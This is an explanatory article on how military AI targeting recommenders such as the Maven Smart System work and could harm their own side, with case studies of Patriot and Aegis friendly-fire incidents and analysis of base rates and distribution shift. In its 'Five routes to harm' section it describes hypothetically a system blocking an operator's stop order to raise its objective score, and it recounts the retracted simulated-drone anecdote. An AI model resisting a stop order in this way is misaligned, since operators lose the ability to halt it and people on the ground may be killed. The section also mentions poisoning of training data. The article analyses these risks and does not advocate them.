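# Could a military AI targeting system turn against its operators? How target recommenders fail and how engineers limit the harm

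## What is an AI targeting system, and how could it turn on its operators?

An AI targeting system is software that detects, classifies, ranks or proposes targets for attack, whether or not a human approves each one. Armed forces turned to such software because their cameras and radars collect more than people can examine. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery (Center for Strategic and International Studies, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). Ukraine has adopted a system called Delta, and Israel has adopted Gospel and Lavender (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, Georgetown University, 2026).

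The best-known American example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System (MSS). It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employee protests, and the data-integration company Palantir became the main industrial partner. Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) that more than 100,000 people used MSS by September 2026, about twice as many as in January. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. These figures do not show how many of the targets the staff had identified correctly.

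The operators of such a system are the people who use it and the force they belong to, including allies. NATO's own version of MSS reached full technical operational capability in June 2026, according to NATO (2026). Harm to operators is a narrower subject than harm to civilians, though some of the same faults can cause both. In February 2026, a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A month later, the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a part, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*.

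### From a satellite image to a strike

A satellite might take an optical or radar image of a truck-mounted missile launcher at the edge of a wood. MSS combines such images with drone video, ground radar, signals intelligence and written reports. In 2024, the MSS installation at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS.

The next steps are detection and classification. A computer-vision model, a program that has learned from labelled images, marks a patch of pixels as an object and gives it a class. The models that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps uses have classes for missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships, according to Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, and their results reach the whole staff in real time as a layer in MSS. The launcher now appears in a yellow box on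 the user's screen. The class gives the type of object but not which side it belongs to, and allied armies use launchers and towed guns too. To mark the object as friendly or hostile, a person or system has to combine the image with other information, such as the positions that friendly units report.

The software also links this detection to earlier and later ones that match it in place and time. These linked detections form a track, the system's running record of one object's position, speed and identity. A wrong link can give one object the identity of another.

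The system then gives each detection a score for the model's confidence in its label. MSS attaches such scores to potential targets, according to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*. A second score can represent how much the commander wants that kind of object destroyed. CSIS gives no formula for combining the two, but a simple rule would multiply them. In an invented example, a launcher has a priority of 10 and a supply truck a priority of 3. A launcher detected at 60 per cent confidence scores 6, and a truck detected at 95 per cent scores 2.85. The launcher ranks higher even though its label is less certain, so an analyst working down the list sees it first.

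The ranked list leads to target nominations, which are proposals to consider an object or person for attack. For planned air strikes, staff place nominated targets on a joint prioritised list. In the 72-hour planning cycle that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe, this list closes 36 hours before the day of the strikes. A separate no-strike list contains objects that the force must not attack. Urgent targets go through a faster procedure, for which commanders keep a few aircraft in reserve.

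A person approves the attack. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a detected target, and MSS lists the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user chooses one and orders the strike from the same screen. For artillery, once a person has approved the strike, MSS sends the target's details and the fire order directly to the software that controls the guns. Afterwards, sensors scan the site again, analysts assess the damage, and their findings are used to draw up the next target list.

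### The recommender in the middle

Between detection and approval, the pipeline works as a recommender system, which is software that scores many candidates and shows a person a ranked short list. Online shops and video sites use the same design. A video site narrows its huge library to a smaller set of candidates, predicts how likely the viewer is to watch each one, and shows the videos with the highest scores.

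| | Shopping or video recommender | Target recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Products or clips that sellers and makers describe themselves | Objects that a model has detected and labelled, some of them friendly or civilian |
| Score | Predicted chance of a click, a purchase or a long viewing | Confidence in the label, together with military priority |
| Feedback | Clicks and purchases in great numbers, often within seconds | Analysts' corrections, and damage assessments of the objects that someone attacked |
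| Cost of an error | A suggestion that the customer ignores | A wasted weapon, a missed enemy, or dead civilians or friendly troops |

The comparison is weakest on feedback. A viewer can immediately and easily correct a clip's score by skipping it. A damage assessment determines whether the weapon destroyed the object, but the wreckage may not show whether the label was right. Objects low on the list may never get a second look. Faults in the scores can therefore go unnoticed for longer. An enemy also has every reason to hide a launcher or build a false one, whereas online sellers want their products to be recognized.

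Later in the process, a second recommendation algorithm in MSS proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets for a given strike. An error there results in the wrong weapon for the correct target, which endangers friendly forces less than a wrong target would but is still dangerous if they are close by.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came to the system after the image models. Palantir supplies them through its Artificial Intelligence Platform software, and the first was Claude, from the American company Anthropic. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. He said they can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft courses of action. An anonymous official at the same agency told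 her that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats these figures without explaining how they were measured, and they concern speed, not accuracy. A language model can also influence a target list indirectly. If its summary describes three vehicles as a missile battery, that description may affect how an analyst interprets the next detection.

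### Decision support, autonomous weapons and older machines

MSS is a decision support system, meaning that it provides information or recommendations and a person decides. Military staffs have used such systems since the 1970s, when programmers relied on intricate decision trees, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Newer ones learn patterns from data and do more than advise. Their defining functions, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, include automating steps that carry out a decision and connecting directly to combat systems, so very little work may separate a recommendation from an attack.

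Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The full definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The definition depends on the human's role rather than the sophistication of the technology, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains.

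Old machines can therefore be more autonomous than new ones. In the 1980s the US military deployed Patriot, a land-based air defence system, and Aegis, its counterpart on warships. Both used expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists, and could engage incoming aircraft and missiles automatically once operators switched on that mode. MSS relies on far newer models but still leaves the attack to a person. Mistakes are also harder to trace in the newer software. An engineer can read an expert system's rules and find the condition that caused a mistake, but a learned model stores its behaviour in a vast set of numerical weights that nobody can read in the same way.

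The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons is moving. In May 2026, Palantir's representatives told the defence publisher Janes that a human could approve a target and leave the software to connect everything from sensor to weapon, though this is a supplier's account of its own product (Rozouvan, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the Pentagon treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system, the reason being that a person who approves one item on a list has not chosen what went on the list. The objection is that the label would also cover systems in which a human really does decide, and people already use several different terms for autonomy as if they were one, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In June 2026,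 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. No new text appears to be public yet.

### Five routes to harm

The first edition of the directive, from 2012, already listed causes of "unintended engagements", including human error, malfunctions, faulty code, enemy cyber attacks and infiltration of the supply chain, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons autonomy*. "Turning on its operators" can mean five things, which differ in who or what causes the harm and in the evidence that would prove it.

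The simplest way a targeting system can turn on its operators is by error. For example, a model might label an allied launcher as an enemy one, an analyst agrees, and the artillery fires. Automated weapons have harmed their own side this way, most notoriously when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. To establish that a system erred, investigators need the sensor data, the label and the track from the moment of the decision, and ideally a test that reproduces the mistake from the same input.

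The recommendation process can also degrade while every component works as well as it did when purchased. Data become outdated, commanders ask for more targets, and analysts spend less time on each. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of air planners, who still use spreadsheets. If new information moves an object from the target list to the no-strike list but a planner works from yesterday's copy, the result can be civilian deaths or even fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. They expect a shared AI system to fix this problem, and it probably would, but it would also send any wrong entry to everyone at once. This kind of decline is hard to detect from a single strike and would appear as a trend over many nominations, such as a rising share that later proves wrong.

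An enemy may manipulate the system from outside, with decoys and false signals, or from inside, by corrupting the data a model learns from. The harm may look exactly like the result of an accidental error. A trace of interference distinguishes it, such as an altered record, an intruder in the network, or a pattern that changes the model's label for any image containing it.

The company that builds or maintains the software may also be able to alter, restrict or withhold it. This would be more likely to leave a unit without a working tool in the middle of an operation than to turn a weapon on that unit. A US government order, NSPM-11, calls for contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The order followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the permitted uses of Claude, during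 which a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, admitted that the department had depended on a single AI vendor. Contracts and access rights would show whether a supplier could interfere in this way, but proving that one had done so would require a record of the change and its effects.

Finally, a system could act against its operators in pursuit of its objective, the quantity that training or programming makes the software increase. If that quantity counts destroyed targets and gives no weight to an order to stop, blocking the order can raise the score. The system could do this without anger or a wish to rebel, but it would need some way to act on its surroundings, which a program that only sorts a list doesn't have. This is the only one of the five that resembles the popular picture, found in *The Terminator* and in a US Air Force officer's 2023 story about a simulated drone that killed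 its operator. The officer later described the story as a thought experiment.

It is also the hardest to prove. A strike on friendly troops would not be enough, since a wrong or planted label could have caused it. Investigators would have to rule out those causes, then show that the system had an alternative, that the harmful action served its objective better, and that the behaviour disappears when engineers change only the objective.

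## Have automated weapons already harmed their own side?

Yes. Between 1991 and 2024, faults in automated air defences contributed to the deaths of 28 American soldiers, two British airmen and an American pilot. They also contributed to the loss of another American jet, whose crew ejected in time. The best-documented cases come from air defence because armed forces automated it early. A crew may have less than a minute to respond to an incoming missile, so designers had computers track and classify objects and, in some modes, fire at them.

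All of these losses were errors, the simplest of the five routes to harm. Investigators found a rounding fault, an overly broad rule, false tracks and broken identification equipment. They also found that some crews and commanders did not know about the faults or had not prepared for them. No investigator found a system that pursued its objective against its operators.

### A slow clock at Dhahran, 1991

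On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud, a short-range ballistic missile, hit a barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. It wounded another 97 people, and no Patriot missile was launched to intercept it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way Patriot's computer handled time.

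Patriot's radar first searches a wide area. When it detects an object that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next and defines a small region, called the range gate, around that point. It then processes only the echoes from inside the gate. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud, and the battery can fire. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer discards the echo of a real missile.

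The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer converted that count to seconds using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the result was slightly short. Based on GAO's figures, each tick lost about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to about a third of a second.

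| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift in the table is the clock error multiplied by a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Israeli data had shown a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. If the table's 55 metres is that 20 per cent, the gate was about 275 metres across. A target that should be at the centre falls outside once the shift exceeds half that width, which happens after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate was off by two and a half times its own width.

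Engineers had designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft in Europe, where it would move often and run for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia, crews kept it in one place and left it running. The Army's Patriot Project Office received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software five days later. But Army officials assumed that other crews did not run the system for eight hours at a stretch, and they never used the data to calculate when tracking would fail. On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

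The software fault was therefore small and had a known remedy, but the battery's crew lacked the one number they needed to know when to use it. GAO's finding explains why the battery did not fire, but a shot might have missed and failed to save the barracks even if the clock had been correct. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long dispute over how well Patriot worked. A target recommender could similarly harm its operators by leaving a real launcher off its list.

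### The Tornado and the F-16, March 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and the symbol on the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The soldiers followed the rules of engagement for self-defence, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

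The British board of inquiry named eight contributory factors, including the classification rule. The rule's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent happened to meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

IFF, the coded radio exchange by which a friendly aircraft identifies itself, should have prevented the mistake. The battery sent its query and got no reply, which can mean that the aircraft is an enemy, its transponder is broken or a code is missing. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had tested the equipment before take-off, and the navigator had checked the switches. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a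 simpler unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as another factor, though a failed power supply would presumably have disabled that mode too.

The battery was also operating without its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board believed that with a fuller picture of the airspace, the soldiers would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

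Accounts differ on how long the soldiers had to decide. The board put it at about one minute. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, put it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. The difference matters because the board thought that if the soldiers had waited, the Tornado would probably have been reclassified as its flight path changed. They could have waited if they had a minute, but ten seconds would have left almost no time to check anything.

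The American inquiry drew a narrower conclusion. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the soldiers had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is consistent with the British evidence but leaves out the broad rule that led the system to classify an aircraft with no transponder signal as a missile.

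On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar, and nobody was hurt, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that the battery was preparing to fire and the pilot prevented a disaster by shooting first. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, described the battery as one "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". The automated system threatened a friendly pilot, but a radar lock does not prove that it would have fired on him.

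### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that crews could check targets again before any launch. The computers stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier from a mission near Karbala when Patriot screens displayed an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."

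According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the officer who ordered the launchers made ready meant only to prepare. But the computer was in automatic mode and already set to engage the track, and it was held back only because the launchers were on standby. Once a launcher was ready, it fired, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets. Keeping the launchers on standby was an extra safeguard, but it meant that an order to ready them was also an order to shoot. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

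The investigators and Hawley explain the missile symbol differently. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports Central Command's summary, which said that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile but did not explain how. Hawley wrote that electromagnetic interference had created a track where there was no object, and that the interceptor, which carries its own seeker, then searched for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead. If Hawley was right, better rules for telling jets from missiles might not have helped, because the system first detected something that did not exist rather than misclassifying a real aircraft.

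Other reporting makes false tracks plausible. Riggs (2004), a television reporter with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion, wrote in *Blue On Blue* that he saw missile symbols on screens when no missile was there. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at soldiers not to shoot, and the soldiers said they had nearly brought down a Navy jet. An internal Army document recorded similar false tracks at a battery in Jordan, but the Army had not told the units in Kuwait. Riggs's account of the shootdown itself relies on unnamed sources. He also reported that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working, which may be why nobody reconciled the competing explanations.

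Central Command found that matching reports from different units had made operators "increasingly confident" that they were tracking the same hostile missile. Three matching reports are strong confirmation only if their errors are independent. Similar radars running the same software could all make the same mistake, and each crew also heard what the others believed.

According to Riggs's sources, the second F/A-18 also turned into a missile symbol on the screen of a battery about 100 miles further south, but officers there held their fire despite an order to launch while they checked the flight data. Those data show whether an object is moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The battery that shot down White's jet could have called up the same data, but it was the apparent target and had only seconds. The next day, its screen showed 15 missiles at once. It had lost contact with headquarters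 and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the display and did nothing.

Accounts also conflict over who was to blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures. The Washington Post reported that Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley wrote that a later Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at headquarters because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had acted as the Army had trained them to.

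### How the Army came to trust Patriot

The Defense Science Board identified three broader weaknesses behind the incidents. The encrypted mode of IFF "performed very poorly", as it already had in many exercises. American air defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". Operators had also learned to trust a largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. When friendly flights so greatly outnumber enemy missiles, false alarms are dangerous even if a classifier is very accurate.

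The same automation also protected troops. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. A system that waited longer before firing would have been safer for the Tornado but perhaps more dangerous for soldiers under missile attack.

Some of the danger in Patriot's automatic mode dates from its original design. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that its engagement logic was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works in lower and far more crowded airspace. The Army originally told crews not to use automatic mode, but the 1991 war made it seem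 necessary and successful against ballistic missiles.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how this could have led to the shootdowns. American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the 2003 war, nine against missiles and two (18 per cent) against friendly aircraft. Hawley and his colleagues found that earlier operational tests had revealed misclassified tracks. Developers had not fully corrected the problem, and the crews' training did not include information about it. The Army had also placed inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines rather than judgement.

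Hawley had warned of such accidents in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he was not neutral. But the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about trust and training.

The problem was hard to fix. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but in Hawley's view it effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile could hit before a unit received permission to fire. The Army later added more supervision of firing decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Yet Hawley found that fratricides and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent" in 2006 tests of new software. In 2017 he wrote that they still occurred, especially when a test departed from its script.

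### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's F/A-18 Super Hornets in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the carrier and its escorts. The ships were fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement that was attacking them with drones and anti-ship missiles.

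In the weeks before the shootdown, Gettysburg's IFF equipment failed repeatedly. It sometimes displayed outdated information or did not match replies to the tracks on the ship's other systems, according to witnesses in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share positions, had also deteriorated. On the night of the shootdown, it went down for about three hours after the carrier launched strikes on Yemen, according to Marine Corps Times, citing the Navy's investigation.

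The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned strike jets to intercept drones and missiles. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors with concerns. As aircraft returned, some radio messages went unanswered, and watchstanders on the cruiser believed that all friendly jets had landed. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was having problems. Two Super Hornets still in the air appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly".

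At 11.25 p.m., Gettysburg fired at the first jet after identifying it as an anti-ship cruise missile. The jet had been refuelling other aircraft and was approaching the carrier to land. Its two crew members first thought the interceptor was aimed at a drone, then saw it turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. Rescuers recovered both. A second interceptor followed another Super Hornet, whose pilot accelerated and kept his hand on the ejection handle. The interceptor's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet before falling into the sea. Gettysburg targeted a third jet but did not fire.

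Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, according to TWZ.

The ship's watchstanders did not know that their IFF equipment was not reliably identifying friendly aircraft. In 2003, the Tornado's crew had not known that their transponder was silent. In both cases, the people deciding whether to fire treated the lack of a friendly reply as evidence about the aircraft, when it was caused by faulty equipment.

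Investigators still held Hodges responsible, finding his decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. They also found that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with little awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown operating with the strike group. The Navy's public statement, quoted by Janes, cited a lack of integrated training, of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser and of cohesion across the group. The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025.

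That sentence mentions only human factors, but Navy officials told reporters that the IFF fault also affected other ships. According to TWZ, the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in the ships' Aegis system, and officials said the wider repair was still under way. A defect shared by many ships is strong evidence that the failure was not simply one captain's mistake. However, the Navy blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions, and the public accounts don't make clear how far Aegis, rather than a person, was responsible for the missile label.

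### Accidents that belong in a different category

Two other well-known accidents involved automated equipment but no mistaken choice of target. In October 2007, a computer-controlled anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise. The press initially suspected its software, but officials attributed the accident to a mechanical failure. In November 2013, a drone serving as a practice target malfunctioned and struck the cruiser USS Chancellorsville during a trial off California, slightly injuring two sailors.

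Friendly fire can also happen with little automation. The United States lost three F-15E jets over Kuwait in March 2026, and press reports, which carry less weight than an inquiry's findings, blame a human pilot. If they are right, one person's mistake destroyed as many aircraft as the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns combined.

### Was machine learning involved?

Machine learning probably wasn't involved in any of these cases. Patriot's 1991 fault was an ordinary arithmetic error in a computer based on a 1970s design. In 2003, Patriot applied criteria that people had programmed into it. Navy officials attributed Gettysburg's technical problems to software code and IFF. No investigator seems to have explicitly ruled out machine learning, so this conclusion is based on how they described the equipment.

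The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* nevertheless lists the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown as a failure of an AI system. That label is defensible if "AI" is used in its older sense, which includes expert systems. The entry also names the Navy as the system's user, although the Army operated Patriot.

These accidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often a modern image model would mistake an allied launcher for an enemy one, but they are more informative about the equipment around the model. Maven also depends on other data to tell friend from foe, so if a data link fails without warning, a correct detection can still lead to an attack on an ally. An inquiry into a learned model would also be harder, since the British board could at least read the criteria that the Tornado had met.

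### What recurs, and why it gives no accident rate

In the fatal Patriot cases and aboard Gettysburg, somebody knew about an important fault before the accident. Israeli data had revealed the clock error, exercises had exposed poor IFF, tests had produced misclassified tracks, and Gettysburg's crew had seen its equipment fail for weeks. The people who had to decide received no warning or one too vague to use. Specialists had also widely discussed the lessons of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, but Hawley found no mention of the case in the Army's human-factors documents on Patriot.

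These cases show that known faults can kill when nobody passes on the warning, but not how often this happens. After a system fails, investigators search its history for warnings and usually find some. Complex weapons that have never hit friendly forces also have known defects, but nobody writes a long report on how they avoided an accident.

Poor records are another recurring problem. In 1991, American commanders declined to attach external data recorders to Patriot because they feared the devices might shut it down. Israeli commanders used recorders, and the data revealed the clock error. If Riggs's sources were right, investigators of the 2003 F/A-18 incident lacked recordings from the battalion involved.

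The figure of 18 per cent is also easy to misuse. It is the share of Patriot engagements that were fratricides, two out of 11. If each engagement were an independent trial, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. Even that range is unreliable, because the engagements involved similar software and training, and commanders changed their procedures after the first shootdown. The same two losses amount to about one in 20,500 coalition flights. Neither rate can be applied to a system that ranks ground targets.

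Neither figure includes close calls. Soldiers in Kuwait nearly fired at a Navy jet before the invasion, and Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of other close calls in 1991. Mistaken strikes on ground targets may be even harder to count. A carrier's crew notices at once when one of its jets fails to return, but a destroyed truck may stay recorded as an enemy vehicle unless someone on the ground identifies the wreck.

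## Why do accurate classifiers still mistake friends for enemies?

When nearly everything a classifier examines is friendly, it can label 99.9 per cent of objects correctly and still raise more false alarms than correct ones, even without enemy deception or broken equipment. Accuracy also depends on the test conditions. A model that recognises tanks on dry ground may miss them in snow, or label an allied vehicle as an enemy.

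### When friends far outnumber enemies

Three numbers determine how far an operator can trust an alarm. Sensitivity (S) is the share of real targets that the system detects. The false-positive rate (F) is the share of non-targets that it wrongly labels as targets. The base rate (B) is the share of real targets among everything it examines. Together they give the share of alarms that are real:

S × B ÷ (S × B + F × (1 − B))

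In 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine missiles, and coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties. A classifier that detected every missile and mislabelled only 0.1 per cent of the friendly flights would raise nine true alarms and about 41 false ones, so only 18 per cent of its alarms would be real. The error rate is hypothetical, so it is a coincidence that fratricides also made up 18 per cent of Patriot engagements.

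The number of sorties is only a proxy for the number of tracks, because several batteries may each observe the same flight many times. The Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 Patriot units in the region could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. A classifier would need a false-positive rate of 0.00045 per cent to produce only nine false alarms in two million observations. That figure probably overstates the difficulty, since repeated observations of one aircraft are not independent chances to make a mistake.

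The number of missiles is also debatable. According to Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Iraq fired six more that Patriot crews did not try to intercept because of where they would land. An Army report cited in *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) documents 23 launches in all. Counting all 23 raises the share of real alarms to 36 per cent, but most would still be false.

The same classifier's alarms would be far more trustworthy during a heavy missile attack. With 500 missiles and 500 aircraft in the sky, it would raise 500 true alarms and, on average, 0.5 false ones. The Patriot crews could reasonably have trusted the display in those conditions.

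Commanders can sometimes raise the base rate by choosing where to use a system. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson says officials have argued that civilian ships would have time to leave a marked area of sea in a Pacific war, and that less accurate algorithms would then be acceptable there. These algorithms might detect a ship without recognising which ship it is. Such a detector has a false-positive rate of 100 per cent for any friendly ship still in the area, and Manson added that commanders would have to be very careful of their own vessels.

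### The price of fewer false alarms

Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, the score an object must reach before the system reports it, but some real missiles then fall below it too. The table shows this trade-off for an invented classifier whose scores form two bell curves, one for aircraft and one for missiles, with centres five standard deviations apart.

| False-positive rate | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Average number of missiles missed, out of nine | Share of alarms that are real |
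|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 410 | 0.03 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 0.25 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 4.1 | 0.9 | 66% |
| 0.001% | 0.4 | 2.1 | 94% |

Moving from the second row to the last removes about 40 false alarms and lets nearly two more missiles through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is. If a missed missile and a lost jet were equally bad, a crew should fire only when the sensor evidence is at least 4,556 times as likely to come from a missile as from an aircraft, because there were 4,556 friendly flights for every missile. If a missed missile were 14 times as bad, the ratio of the 28 deaths at Dhahran to the two in the Tornado, the evidence would need to be only about 325 times as likely. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so to reduce both, engineers need sensors or models that separate the two curves further.

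The Army has also changed its procedures so that Patriot crews must engage aircraft manually. Crews still typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode, according to the Army manual quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The change protects an aircraft only if the system labels it as an aircraft. Patriot labelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the same error would still put a jet in the category that crews usually engage automatically.

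### What changes between training and the battlefield

The calculation so far assumes fixed error rates. These rates change under distribution shift, when the data a model processes in use differs from its training data, and often nobody has measured the new rates yet.

A change of background alone can greatly reduce a model's success rate. Maven models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). The review does not define success, so the drop could reflect missed people, false detections or both.

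Weather and damage also change how a target looks. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models were not adapted to snow or to tanks. Manson told Bateman that American staff collected more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight, using images of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. Tanks that had lost their turrets were also a problem. A burnt-out tank with no turret is no longer a useful target, but a model trained only on intact tanks cannot reliably tell it from a working one.

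Camouflage reduces a classifier's sensitivity. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets there because crews hide their vehicles. He thought it would work better in a large offensive, when vehicles are in the open. A system that has performed well against exposed vehicles may therefore do much worse once the front stops moving and crews hide them.

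A new viewpoint can cause similar problems. Engineers adapted Maven algorithms, which had looked for objects such as tanks in satellite images, to recognise Chinese ships from drones. The algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but Manson said automatic target recognition had not been successful on these drones. The new viewpoint was only part of the problem, as she also blamed late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting software to many types of drone.

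For the operators' own safety, the most important gap in training data is allied equipment. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article in Small Wars Journal, describes a hypothetical case in which a coalition partner uses a Soviet-designed T-72 tank. The model has seen T-72s only as enemy vehicles, so it labels this one hostile with 89 per cent confidence. The same mistake could happen in practice, because Ukraine and Russia both use T-72s and an overhead image may contain nothing that distinguishes them.

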